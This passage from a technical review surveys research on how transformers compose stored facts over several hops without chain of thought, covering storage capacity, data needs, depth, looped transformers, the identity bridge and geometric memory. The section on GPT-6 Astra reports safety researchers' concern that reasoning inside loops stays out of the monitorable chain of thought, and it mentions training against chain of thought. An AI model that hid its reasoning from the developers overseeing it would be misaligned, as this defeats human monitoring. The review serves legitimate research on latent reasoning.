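with both terms in bits. For two-hop questions, both terms depend on which method the model uses, so they did the calculation for each of the three methods and checked which one put the models closest to 2 bits per parameter.

Without chain of thought, the results fit two stored copies of each fact far better than either alternative. With chain of thought, the models learned more than they could have stored with two copies, and nearly as much as one copy would allow.

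The fit is not exact, because these models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on one-hop questions. If that is their true capacity, the two-hop results suggest somewhat less than two full copies. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that they were testing two assumptions at once, the capacity and the method. They also found that the bridge entity was no easier to read inside the models that seemed to chain facts than inside those that seemed to memorise answers.

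Tests on held-out questions independently support the idea that a model keeps two separate tables. Practising a fact as a first hop didn't help the models use it as a second hop, which Ye and colleagues also found. Practising it as a second hop didn't help them use it as a first hop either.

In another experiment, Johnston and colleagues got small models stuck in the flat-table method. They gave each person only four relations, so there were four times as many distinct two-hop questions as one-hop questions. The training data still contained ten two-hop examples for every one-hop example, so each two-hop answer came up 2.5 times as often as each single fact. The models memorised two-hop answers until they had no capacity left. To learn the single facts, they would have had to give up some of those answers, and their predictions would have got worse at first. They never learned to chain, although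 they had enough parameters to do much better by chaining.

This qualifies the finding of Wang, Yue and colleagues that a higher ratio of two-hop questions to facts makes a network learn to chain sooner. Their networks were large enough to memorise the training data and still learn to chain. A model without that spare capacity may never switch from memorising to chaining.

Looped transformers can avoid the second copy, but they don't store more per parameter. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that they also store about 2 bits per parameter, though looping improves performance on a task that requires manipulating stored knowledge.

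### How much training data does another hop take?

Even a model with room to store a copy of the facts for each hop has to learn to use those copies. Yao and colleagues measured how much training this takes for chains of two, three and four hops. They arranged 500 invented people in five levels of 100 and gave each person 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "sponsor", to random people one level up. Every question started at the bottom level. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on all the single facts and a random sample of the multi-hop questions, then tested it on multi-hop questions left out of training.

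The table shows the smallest training set they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy:

| | Possible questions | Questions in training | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Three hops | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Four hops | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

With half as many training questions, accuracy was below 7% for both three and four hops. The model needed ten times as many questions for each extra hop, even though the number of facts to learn stayed the same. In a smaller world with 10 relations, each extra hop took four or five times as many questions. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops, but three chain lengths and a few training-set sizes give only a rough idea of the curve.

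At four hops, the model answered all the test questions correctly after training on only an eighth of the possible questions, so it wasn't simply memorising more answers. In the smaller world, larger versions of GPT-2, with up to about 770 million parameters, needed just as much training data. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 didn't reduce the amount needed in the larger world.

To find out why longer chains need so much data, Yao and colleagues limited the first two hops of the four-hop questions to a single relation each. The model then learned from 20,000 questions instead of 2 million, and the number needed rose quickly as they allowed more relations. They conclude that longer chains need more data mainly because they have more relation combinations, not because they contain more facts. But if the first two relations never change, a model can memorise where they lead from each of the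 100 starting people and treat the two hops as one. The restriction may therefore have shortened the chain as well as reduced the number of combinations.

### How far does a curriculum help?

Training on easier questions first considerably reduces the amount of data needed. Yao and colleagues started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones. The model then needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Including the 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions it also saw, the total fell to about a ninth of the original. For three hops, the number of three-hop questions needed fell from 200,000 to 40,000. The requirement still rises with each hop, but much more slowly.

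The order of the questions mattered, because mixing in the same easier questions from the start, for the same number of training steps, still left the model needing 2 million four-hop questions. Patching suggested that this was because the layers for the first three hops became important at about the same time without a curriculum, around step 17,000. With a curriculum, the model first learned the early hops in its lower layers, then added later hops in the layers above.

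*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a task that alternates between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights. For example, the prompt might state that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the model has to supply the link from quarterback to football. The result covers a broad class of learning methods that is a standard stand-in for gradient descent. A learner in this class that sees only examples with k steps needs an amount of data or computation that grows exponentially with k. A suitably designed transformer that also sees examples with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps can learn the task with an amount that grows only polynomially.

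In their theory, mixed data works as well as a curriculum, whereas Yao and colleagues got only modest gains from mixing. Both results can hold, because a polynomial bound can still be large and the tasks and training procedures differ. Whether mixing works as well as a curriculum matters for large models because pretraining usually mixes easy and hard text rather than ordering it by difficulty.

### Does each hop need another layer?

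Yao and colleagues examined the internal vectors of the model that had learned four-hop questions. The questions ended with the person's name, as in "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", so the model couldn't retrieve a bridge while reading the relations. It did the whole chain at the final position, just before the answer. When they replaced the vector at that position with one from a question that had a different first bridge, the replacement affected the answer most in layer 1. For the second bridge the effect was mainly in layers 2 and 3, and for later hops in deeper layers.

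They then trained shallower models in the smaller world, using amounts of data that had been enough for 12 layers:

| | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The model needed one more layer than the number of hops to get above 90%. This result is for a fixed amount of training data, and a shallower model might do better with more.

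Yao and colleagues also argue mathematically that depth must grow with the number of hops. A position can't attend to later ones, so the positions that hold the relations contain no information about the person, whose name comes at the end. Attention therefore has to carry a summary of the relations to the last four tokens. With L layers, H attention heads, vectors of d numbers and p bits per number, this summary has at most 4LHdp bits.

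Suppose also that where the model attends doesn't depend on who the person is. The summary is then the same for everyone, so it has to contain enough information to give the right answer for any person. In the worst case, k relations can combine into at least 1.5ᵏ different mappings from people to answers, and telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits. It follows that

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

For a model the size of GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million. The bound therefore requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops, so it can't explain why four hops took five layers. The experiments give much stronger evidence than the theorem does that extra hops require extra layers. The theorem is also limited by its assumption about attention, and Yao and colleagues don't know whether the proof needs it.

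When the facts are in the prompt, a transformer can use far fewer layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) constructs one that follows k hops in about log₂ k + 2 layers, so sixteen hops take six layers. Once every position stores where one hop leads, the next layer can combine pairs of hops into jumps of two, the layer after that can combine those into jumps of four, and so on, doubling each time.

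To use doubling with stored facts, a model would need a way to represent "the mother of the spouse of" before it knew whose spouse was meant. One option is to store the answer to every two-hop question as a single entry, then look up two entries in a row to answer a four-hop question. In the world of 1,000 entities, this takes two copies of the two-hop table, or 2 million bits, compared with 0.4 million bits for four copies of the single facts. The model would need fewer layers but five times as much storage.

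Extra width doesn't seem to be a good substitute for depth in practice. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that, within the training time allowed, adding layers brought direct answers to logic problems up to the level of chain of thought, but adding attention heads didn't.

### What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

The best-known theoretical limits on chaining also concern facts in the prompt. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each of n possible mothers, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. They proved that a single attention layer with H heads, each of which outputs d numbers of p bits, cannot answer all such questions correctly if

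H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The proof uses three imaginary people. Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace can tell Xavier who John's mother is. But Faye doesn't know which mother matters when she sends her message, so she must send all n professions, which takes n log₂ n bits. Xavier stands for the position that produces the answer. In one layer, each attention head can bring that position only a weighted sum of Faye's part of the prompt and one number for the total weight, or (d + 1)p bits.

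A layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, each carrying 64 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the limit applies from about 1,200 people. The failure is gradual. If the list of professions contains twice as much information as the heads can carry, the theorem guarantees errors on at least a sixth of random questions.

Real models have many layers, and a second layer removes this obstacle because the model can find the mother first and then look for her profession. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, therefore studied longer chains. In their task, the prompt defines L functions. Each one takes the previous result and an extra input from the end of the prompt:

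i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_(L−1))

They proved that a GPT-style transformer with L layers can't compute this for every prompt of n tokens if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

A very small transformer can do it with one more layer, and so can a single layer that writes out its steps. The theorem was the first of its kind for models with more than one layer that didn't rely on an unproven conjecture. But its exponent is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two, so if Hdp is about 12,000, as in the GPT-2 example, it applies to a two-layer model only when the prompt has more than 10^1,000 tokens. It shows that no fixed number of layers is enough for arbitrarily long chains and prompts unless the model also gets wider, but it doesn't predict failure on any prompt a person could write.

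Neither theorem carries over directly to stored facts. Faye's difficulty is that her list is in one part of the prompt and Xavier is in another. If the professions are in the weights, the layers at Xavier's position can look them up, and nobody has to send him the list. The model still needs what was described above, a second copy of the facts in a later layer and enough training to create it. Yao and colleagues point out that the result of Chen and colleagues doesn't cover their own task, which has no extra inputs, and that nobody knows whether a similar bound holds.

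A different argument does apply to stored facts. If a widely accepted conjecture about the power of shallow circuits is true, then even with only five entities, there are some sets of relations for which no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow chains of every length. This argument doesn't establish how quickly the number of layers must grow as the chains get longer.

### Do larger models chain facts better or worse?

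Extra parameters provide room for second copies, but they also make memorising easier. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?*, found that this can hurt reasoning. They trained models of different sizes on FB15K-237, a collection of 310,116 real facts about 14,505 entities, with random codes in place of names. They then tested the models on 1,000 facts that were missing from training but that a model might infer from others. For example, if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is C's grandfather. The model had to pick the right entity from ten options.

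As the models grew, their loss on the missing facts first fell and then rose, while their loss on the training facts kept falling. Wang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to excessive memorisation. In artificial collections of facts, the best model size grew with the complexity of the network of facts, by about 124 parameters for each bit of what they call graph search entropy. This measures how unpredictable a random walk from fact to fact is, added up over all the entities. That is about 0.008 bits per parameter, compared with 2 bits for plain storage. The two figures count different kinds of information, so the 250-fold difference between them doesn't measure how many more parameters reasoning takes than storage.

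This result may not hold generally. Accuracy on the real facts dropped only slightly, and loss can rise because a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. The models also saw each fact about 30 times in identical form, which encourages memorising. A later version of the paper, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, makes the milder claim that the best size is the smallest sufficient one, which larger models can match. The task also differs from answering a question about a performer's spouse, because the model has to discover for itself which relations to chain.

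*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* shows that frontier models clearly became better at chaining from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro. This doesn't contradict the experiments of Wang, Tan and colleagues, in which extra parameters hurt beyond a best size, because that size grew when the training data contained more facts. Frontier models learn from vastly more text than the models in those experiments, so they may never reach their best size. The improvement doesn't show that size was the cause, since companies also changed the training data, the training methods and probably the number of layers.

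The November 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models* tests scale in a more controlled way, though with facts in the prompt. The model had to give a birth year that it could find only through another person, without naming that person. Across 64 training runs, only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of public training text, began to show this ability. Even they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

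The frontier results are harder to reconcile with a simple extrapolation from Yao and colleagues. In their experiments, each extra hop multiplied the data requirement by roughly half the number of relations. Pretraining text contains far more than 20 relations, and hardly anyone writes down three-hop facts about atomic numbers and Oscar winners, yet Gemini 3 Pro answered a third of such questions correctly. Large models must therefore learn to chain facts from far fewer training examples per combination than those small models needed. Shorter chains in ordinary text may act as a partial curriculum, or models may transfer what they learn from one kind of chain to another.

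Karmim and colleagues found that size alone didn't produce that kind of transfer in their GPT-2 models. They argue that adding parameters can't make up for a missing training signal.

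## What lets a model chain facts it has never seen combined?

When a standard transformer fails to combine two facts that it learned separately, usually either its later layers hold no copy of the second fact, or the first hop produces a vector for the bridge entity that doesn't retrieve that fact. Looping, which runs the same layers more than once, addresses the first problem by letting both hops use a single copy. The identity bridge, a small addition to the training data, addresses the second. A 2026 design called DiscoLoop addresses both.

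### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, sends its vectors through the same stack of layers several times before it predicts the next token. If f stands for the whole stack and h(r) for the vectors after r loops, then

h(r+1) = f(h(r))

The top layer's output vectors go back into the bottom layer at the same positions. The model generates no text between loops, so this is still latent reasoning. Running four layers twice takes about as much computation as running eight ordinary layers once, but the model stores the weights of only four.

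For the question "Imagine, performer, spouse", two loops would ideally work like this:

1. In the first loop, the layers retrieve John Lennon at the position of "performer", as they would for the single fact.
2. Lennon's vector goes back into the first layer.
3. In the second loop, attention brings Lennon to the position of "spouse", and the layer that stores his marriage retrieves Yoko Ono.

The last step works wherever in the stack the marriage is stored. To see how much this could help, suppose that a model stores one copy of each fact at a random depth and that all its codes match. A chain of k hops fits into a single run only if each fact is in a later layer than the one before, which has a probability of 1/k!. With two loops, the chain can go back to an earlier layer once, and the probability rises to (2ᵏ − k)/k!:

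| Hops | One run | Two loops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% |

A model with twice as many separate layers would do no better than the first column unless training also gave it extra copies of the facts. Real models store some facts in several places, so the true advantage of looping is probably smaller.

### Does sharing layers work?

Wang and colleagues made the last four layers of their eight-layer network share weights with the first four. With 12.6 two-hop questions for each practised fact, the network learned to combine unpractised facts, which had appeared only individually in training. This took much longer than learning to form new combinations of practised facts.

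*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied looping in a four-layer network on a dataset of the same design. The network failed completely on unpractised facts when its layers ran only once. With two loops, it learned to combine them after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four loops after about 2,000. The four-loop network also needed less total training time, even though each step took longer.

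An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, could find the bridge in these questions but never the answer. Both networks had the same depth, so this is good evidence that sharing the weights made the difference.

Looping also helped with longer chains. In a smaller world of 200 entities and 10 relations, Kohli and colleagues started with two-hop questions and added another hop whenever the network reached 95% accuracy on held-out questions. A network trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops. With more loops at test time, it could answer questions with up to 24 hops, longer than any it had seen in training.

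Each chain length had only about 15,000 questions. Yao and colleagues' standard transformers, in a world with the same number of relations, had needed four or five times as many questions for each extra hop. But that experiment used no curriculum, so looping may not explain the whole difference. The long chains also used only practised facts, so they don't show that a looped network can chain many unpractised ones.

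More loops eventually made the answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The right answer's lead over its closest competitor grew for a while and then shrank. Varying the number of loops during training slowed this decline. They also found it useful to stop looping once the prediction had stopped changing and the network was confident in it.

### What does looping do to factual recall?

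In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues argue that many reasoning problems need depth but not many parameters. In one test, networks had to add 32 three-digit numbers. A single layer got none of these sums right when run once and 99.6% when run 12 times, almost matching a network with 12 separate layers.

They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The largest had 24 layers and a billion parameters:

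| Average accuracy | 12 layers | 12 layers, run twice | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 8.2% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 26.9% | 30.8% | 33.9% |
| Mathematical word problems | 26.7% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Simple reasoning tests | 35.7% | 51.2% | 47.5% |

The looped model stores half as many layers as the 24-layer model, yet beat it on word problems and simple reasoning. It closed only about a third of the gap in factual recall, as we would expect if looping adds computation but no room for facts. The reasoning tests put the necessary information in the prompt, so they don't measure how well the models chain stored facts. On a test of that ability, the 24-layer model would have the advantage of more room for second copies of facts, though the looped model would need fewer of them.

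Two compromises preserved more recall. In one, the first and last layers had their own weights and only the middle layers looped. This model had as many parameters as the 12-layer one but scored 11.0% on recall. In the other, Saunshi and colleagues kept all 24 layers separate and added a term to the training loss that pushed successive blocks of four layers towards similar weights. The best version scored 12.5% on recall and 36.4% on word problems, better than the ordinary 24-layer model on both. A model may therefore get some of the benefits of looping even if its layers don't have identical weights.

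### Teaching a network that the bridge is one entity

Looping doesn't guarantee that the vector the network produces for Lennon will work as the key to facts about him. Lin and colleagues address this with the identity bridge, a set of extra training examples in which the input is the name of a bridge entity and the correct output is the same name. For Lennon, the example is "John Lennon → John Lennon". Training on it pushes a network that had separate input and output codes for him to connect them.

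In their main experiments, the training data contained only single facts and these identity examples, with no two-hop questions. Small networks modelled on Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly on the simplest dataset, which had one relation for the first hop and one for the second.

To explain the result, Lin and colleagues analysed a network that adds up one row of scores for each token in the question. The row for "Imagine" contains a score for every possible answer, and so does the row for "John Lennon". The rows for the relations mainly determine what kind of answer is wanted. A tiny version of the table shows the idea:

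| | Score for John Lennon | Score for Yoko Ono |
|---|---|---|
| Row for "Imagine" | 1 | x |
| Row for "John Lennon" | 1 | 1 |

The fact about the performer sets the first score in the "Imagine" row. The identity example and the fact about the marriage set the two scores in Lennon's row. No training example sets x, the score that links "Imagine" directly to Ono.

Gradient descent fills in the missing entry, x, because in this kind of network it favours tables with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when a few patterns account for all the rows. With x = 0, the two rows differ and the norm is √5 (about 2.24). With x = 1, the rows are identical and the norm is 2, its lowest possible value here. The network therefore connects "Imagine" with Ono, although no training example connected them.

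Without the identity example, the lower-left score is unknown too. The norm is then 2 whenever the two unknown scores are equal and lie between −1 and 1, so x = 0 does as well as x = 1 and nothing favours the link. For the full task, with many songs and performers, Lin and colleagues proved that the right answer scores higher than every wrong one if training includes the identity examples and the number of entities is large.

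This may not be chaining, because the network has learned a direct link from the song to the answer, which Lin and colleagues call a shortcut. The shortcut should fail when a song is linked to several people. If the network has also learned who produced "Imagine", the song's row will favour the spouses of both the performer and the producer, and adding up rows gives no reliable way to choose between them. Accuracy did fall steadily in all the networks as the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine.

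The identity examples also seem to work one entity at a time. When Lin and colleagues removed or corrupted some of them, accuracy closely followed the share left intact. The networks apparently had not learned a general rule for turning an answer into the subject of the next question.

Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights recovered much of the lost accuracy on the harder datasets. With these settings, accuracy on two-hop questions rose as the vector for "Imagine, performer" moved closer to the one for "John Lennon" in the network's layers. This looks more like chaining, because the second hop can then work the same way for the description as for the name.

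Xu and colleagues proved a similar result for their simplified one-layer transformer. When trained with identity examples, the model answers every combined question correctly at some point in training, because its vectors for a subject and that subject's bridge become aligned. Without these examples, it fails throughout training. They conclude that the examples are necessary, but this applies only to their setting. Kohli and colleagues' looped networks learned to combine unpractised facts without identity examples, though they trained on two-hop questions about other facts.

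Repeating names in pretraining may be a kind of identity bridge, as Lin and colleagues suggest, but it can't be enough by itself. The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned on invented families could presumably repeat the name "Hay", but they couldn't use her to connect two facts. A model may be able to copy a name from the prompt without connecting it to the vector it produces when it recalls Hay as someone's spouse.

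### Why looping alone can fall short

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested looping on a harder problem. They created two worlds, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts, that shared 50 relations but no entities. Training covered all the single facts in both worlds, plus 10,000 two-hop questions about the first. The out-of-distribution test used two-hop questions about the second world, whose entities had never served as a bridge in training.

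A plain looped network with two loops learned every training example. It scored 71.1% on new questions about the first world, but only 8.3% on those about the second.

The network did find the bridge. After the first loop, the output layer gave the right bridge a probability of almost 1 in both worlds. But the vector it was reading had a cosine similarity of only 0.33 to the bridge's input embedding in the first world and 0.27 in the second. So although the output layer can easily read the name from this vector, the layers in the second loop receive an input quite different from the clean name embeddings they receive in the first.

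Fu and colleagues tested whether this mismatch caused the errors by changing the vector between the loops, without any further training. At the position of the first relation, they replaced the vector h with

(1 − α)h + αe

where e is the input embedding, rescaled, of whichever name the output layer ranked first. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, it approached 100% in both worlds. The facts and the ability to use them must already have been there, so this is unusually direct evidence for the mismatch between codes.

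In a standard transformer, the layers above the middle do not normally receive raw embeddings, so training gives them little reason to learn to use one. This may help explain why Balesni and colleagues saw no benefit from pushing a middle layer's vector towards the bridge entity's input embedding. In a looped transformer, the vector goes back to the first layer, which normally receives raw embeddings.

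Kohli and colleagues had much more success with plain looping, probably because their test was easier. They held out 5% of the facts in a single world where each entity had about 20 facts. Even if training never combined the fact about Lennon's marriage with another, it would almost certainly have used Lennon as a bridge to other facts about him. In the lookup-table model, the network would already have learned to translate Lennon's value vector into his key vector, and it could use the same translation to look up his marriage.

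The amount of training also differed. Kohli and colleagues used about seven two-hop questions per practised fact, compared with two in Fu and colleagues' experiment, and trained some of their networks for more than twice as many passes through the data. More practice might have improved the plain looped network's results in the second world.

Fu and colleagues' intervention could also test whether a mismatched bridge is why He and colleagues' shared-layer networks couldn't use newly added facts as second hops.

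### Feeding the name back in

DiscoLoop builds the correction into the network. After each loop except the last, the output layer gives every token v in the vocabulary a probability p(v) at each position. The network uses these probabilities to average the tokens' input embeddings e(v), rescales the result and adds it to the vector h that goes into the next loop:

new h = h + α × rescaled sum over v of p(v)e(v)

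If the output layer is nearly certain of Lennon, the sum is almost exactly his input embedding. This is like writing his name and reading it back, except that the model produces no text and the next loop keeps everything else in the original vector. The strength α can be fixed or learned separately for each position.

In the two-world test, DiscoLoop scored nearly 100% on both worlds. An ordinary network with the same amount of computation and twice as many separate layers scored below 20% on the first world and essentially zero on the second. When Fu and colleagues wrote the facts as English sentences, such as "Finley's teacher is Anya", DiscoLoop still scored about 95% on the second world, while the plain looped network failed there.

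On three-hop questions about the second world, DiscoLoop reached about 65% accuracy, while the plain looped network stayed near zero. We would expect this if every extra hop required another handover from one loop to the next.

DiscoLoop also stopped relying on memorised answers sooner and more sharply than the other looped network. Early in training, both networks could answer the two-hop training questions after a single loop, so they must have memorised the answers. They lost this ability just as they began to answer new questions correctly.

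It is less clear how well this would work with real names. The average contains embeddings of single tokens, but many names take several. Adding the embedding for "John" would not identify which John the question is about, although the rest of the vector might. Fu and colleagues also pretrained models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for plain looping. The gain is small, and none of the benchmarks isolates the chaining of stored facts.

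### Does looping explain GPT-6 Astra's results?

Following a report by The Information, Kahn (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI used recurrent depth, or looping, in part of GPT-6 Astra's architecture. Some safety researchers were alarmed because reasoning inside the loops doesn't appear in the chain of thought, where developers could monitor it. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed the design.

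Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This limits how much the models could loop, but doesn't show that they loop at all. As Raschka points out, a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would also fit the description.

Subramani suggests that looping may be why Astra can follow longer chains than GPT-5.6 Sol, even if Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. A looped model can retrieve facts from its early layers several times. It can also pass much more information from one loop to the next than a single written token can carry.

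Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence or to training against chain of thought. He finds this unsatisfying because some specific mechanism must allow the additional retrievals. Raschka leans towards OpenAI's explanation. He thinks Astra's strong performance comes mainly from better training methods and data, and that looping might help a bit. But he is discussing the model's general performance, not its ability to chain facts.

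The small experiments make Subramani's suggestion plausible. Kohli and colleagues found a large difference between looped and ordinary networks of the same depth. In the simple calculation above, a second loop raises the share of four-hop chains that fit from 4% to 50%. A limit of twice GPT-4's depth therefore doesn't count against his explanation. But if only part of Astra loops, a second pass gives access only to the facts stored in that part.

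There is also a good case that training is the cause. From GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, models got much better at chaining facts, and nobody has credited looping for that. Better training data could give a model more practice using facts as second hops, which would lead it to store more of them in its later layers. This would be the kind of specific mechanism Subramani asks for, and it needs no loops. The two explanations are compatible, since even looped networks needed practice to learn to chain.

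The most convincing test would be to train two models, one looped and one not, on the same data with the same amount of computation, and compare them on questions like those in SOCRATES. OpenAI could do this at a large scale, and others could do it with smaller models. Others could also start with published looped models such as Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, but comparing one of these with an ordinary model would be weaker evidence because their training data would differ.

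Without access to Astra's internals, researchers could compare questions that chain facts with questions that use the same facts independently. If looping explains the improvement, Astra's advantage over Sol should be much larger when each retrieval depends on the one before than when the model only has to add up several retrieved numbers. A similar advantage on both would favour a more general explanation. A larger advantage on chained questions still wouldn't prove that looping is responsible, because training with more chained facts could produce the same pattern. OpenAI could test this more directly by changing the number of loops in Astra and checking whether it loses its ability to chain facts while still recalling each one.

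## Do transformers store facts as something other than a lookup table?

Looping and the identity bridge help a network chain facts that it has stored as separate entries. A network could also avoid the difficulty by storing the facts in another form. Noroozizadeh and colleagues illustrate the difference with countries and their borders. A lookup table has an entry for each pair of neighbours, while an atlas gives every country a location, which shows that two countries are close even if no fact mentioned them together. The researchers call the atlas-like form geometric memory, and they found that transformers and other networks tend to develop it.

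### Ten thousand paths from one root

Their main evidence comes from a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length branch from one root. The nodes are meaningless tokens, and each link between neighbouring nodes serves as a fact. The model receives a leaf, the last node on a path, and has to write out that path starting from the root.

The first node after the root is the hard one, because the model has to pick the one node out of 10,000 that eventually leads to the given leaf. After that, it only has to output the next node along the path.

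The training data contained every link in the graph, in both directions, and the complete paths to 75% of the leaves. The test used the remaining leaves. Their paths shared nothing but the root with the training paths, so the model couldn't reuse stretches of a path it had practised. In a stricter version, the researchers trained the model to name only the first node, which removed any help from the rest of the path. The table shows how a 12-layer transformer did on the held-out leaves, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues report:

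| Paths | Nodes per path | Whole path correct | First node correct (trained on it alone) | Guessing the first node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 40% | 57% | 0.01% |

(The node counts include the root, so in the longest paths the leaf is eight links away from the first node. The researchers describe this as up to a ten-fold composition.)

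When the links were in the prompt instead of the weights, the same kind of transformer did no better than guessing, even with only two paths. This reverses the usual pattern, in which models combine facts in the prompt more easily than stored ones. But the prompt task also required the model to learn a search procedure that works on any graph, because each prompt contained a new one. In the version with stored links, the model saw the same graph thousands of times.

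Success with stored links is hard to explain with a lookup table, because the model would have to learn eight retrievals in a row from the end result alone. If each step had ten plausible operations, only one in 100 million sequences of eight would be right. The task also lacks the usual aids to learning, such as shorter paths to start with. This is an intuitive argument, not a proof. Existing theorems mostly show that some function in a large class is hard to learn, which doesn't establish that this one is.

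### Two ways to store the same links

Let Φ(u) be the embedding of node u. In the lookup-table model, the score that the network gives to node v after seeing node u is

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The embeddings are arbitrary, and all the links are in the matrix W. In the simplest form of geometric memory, the score is

Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

Here the embeddings themselves have to contain the links. Two nodes score highly together if their vectors point in similar directions.

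Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that such embeddings lie close to the leading eigenvectors of the graph, leaving aside a trivial one that gives every node the same value. The first of these gives each node a number, chosen so that linked nodes differ as little as possible while the numbers add up to zero and their squares have a fixed total. The second does the same, but has to be at right angles to the first. For a tiny path-star graph with two paths, A and B, of three nodes each, they are:

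| | A3 | A2 | A1 | Root | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.78 | −0.97 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.22 | −0.62 | −1 | −0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

Suppose the model is given the leaf A3 and must choose between A1 and B1, neither of which is directly linked to A3. In a lookup table with embeddings at right angles, both score 0, so the table can't distinguish them. With the first row of numbers as embeddings, A1 scores 0.97 × 0.43 = 0.42 and B1 scores −0.42. A single comparison finds the right path, even though A3 and A1 never appeared together.

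The first row alone can't store the links, because the root scores 0 with every node. With both rows, the root scores highest, apart from itself, with its neighbours A1 and B1 (0.62 each), and A3 still scores higher with A1 (−0.14) than with B1 (−0.98). But A1 has exactly the same score, 0.20, with its neighbour A2 and the unconnected B1. A real model has hundreds of dimensions and can weight them differently, but the more exactly its scores reproduce the links, the less information they contain about nodes further away.

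The leading eigenvectors carry long-range information because their weight relative to the others grows with every step through the graph. If one eigenvector is twice as strong as another in the table of direct links, it is 2⁸ = 256 times as strong in the table of eight-step routes. In the trained transformer, a leaf's embedding was indeed closer to the embedding of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths.

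### The memorisation puzzle

It is unclear why a network would learn a map of how entities relate when it could simply store the individual links. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several natural explanations and found that none of them explained it.

A transformer trained only on single links organised its memory in a similar way, though less strongly, so questions about whole paths don't seem to be the only cause of this organisation. When fine-tuned on the path task, the model briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before getting worse again.

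The network also has enough capacity for a lookup table. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, the same architectures could still memorise every link in small graphs. The table is also easier to learn, since it can form in two training steps, while the geometry took a hundred or more.

The remaining possibility is that an atlas is more compact than a table. This would be true for data with many repeated patterns, but not for a graph with about as many links as nodes. For 1,000 nodes in a circle, a table needs about 10 bits to record each node's successor, or 10,000 bits in all, and twice that if it stores both directions. An atlas needs two coordinates for each node, or about 18,000 bits in all.

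To find out where the geometry comes from, the researchers studied a simple version of Node2Vec, an older method for placing the nodes of a graph in space. It consists only of embeddings, with no layers between input and output, so it has no matrix W in which to keep a table. At each training step, its embeddings V change by

ΔV = η C V

where η is the learning rate and C depends on the gap between the true links and the network's predictions. At first, each node's vector resembles only itself, so the network predicts that every node follows itself. Correcting this error shrinks all the patterns in V, and it shrinks jagged patterns, in which linked nodes have very different values, much faster than smooth ones like those in the table. As the jagged patterns fade, neighbouring nodes become more alike and the predictions improve. The pressure on the smooth patterns then falls to zero, and they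 remain.

This preference for the leading eigenvectors is a spectral bias. Earlier theories attributed it to a shortage of dimensions or to penalties on large weights, but here it appeared without either. Noroozizadeh and colleagues support their account with measurements on small graphs and a partial proof. Their account explains how training on single links can produce a global arrangement, but they say they don't know why a deeper network develops this arrangement when it could keep a lookup table instead.

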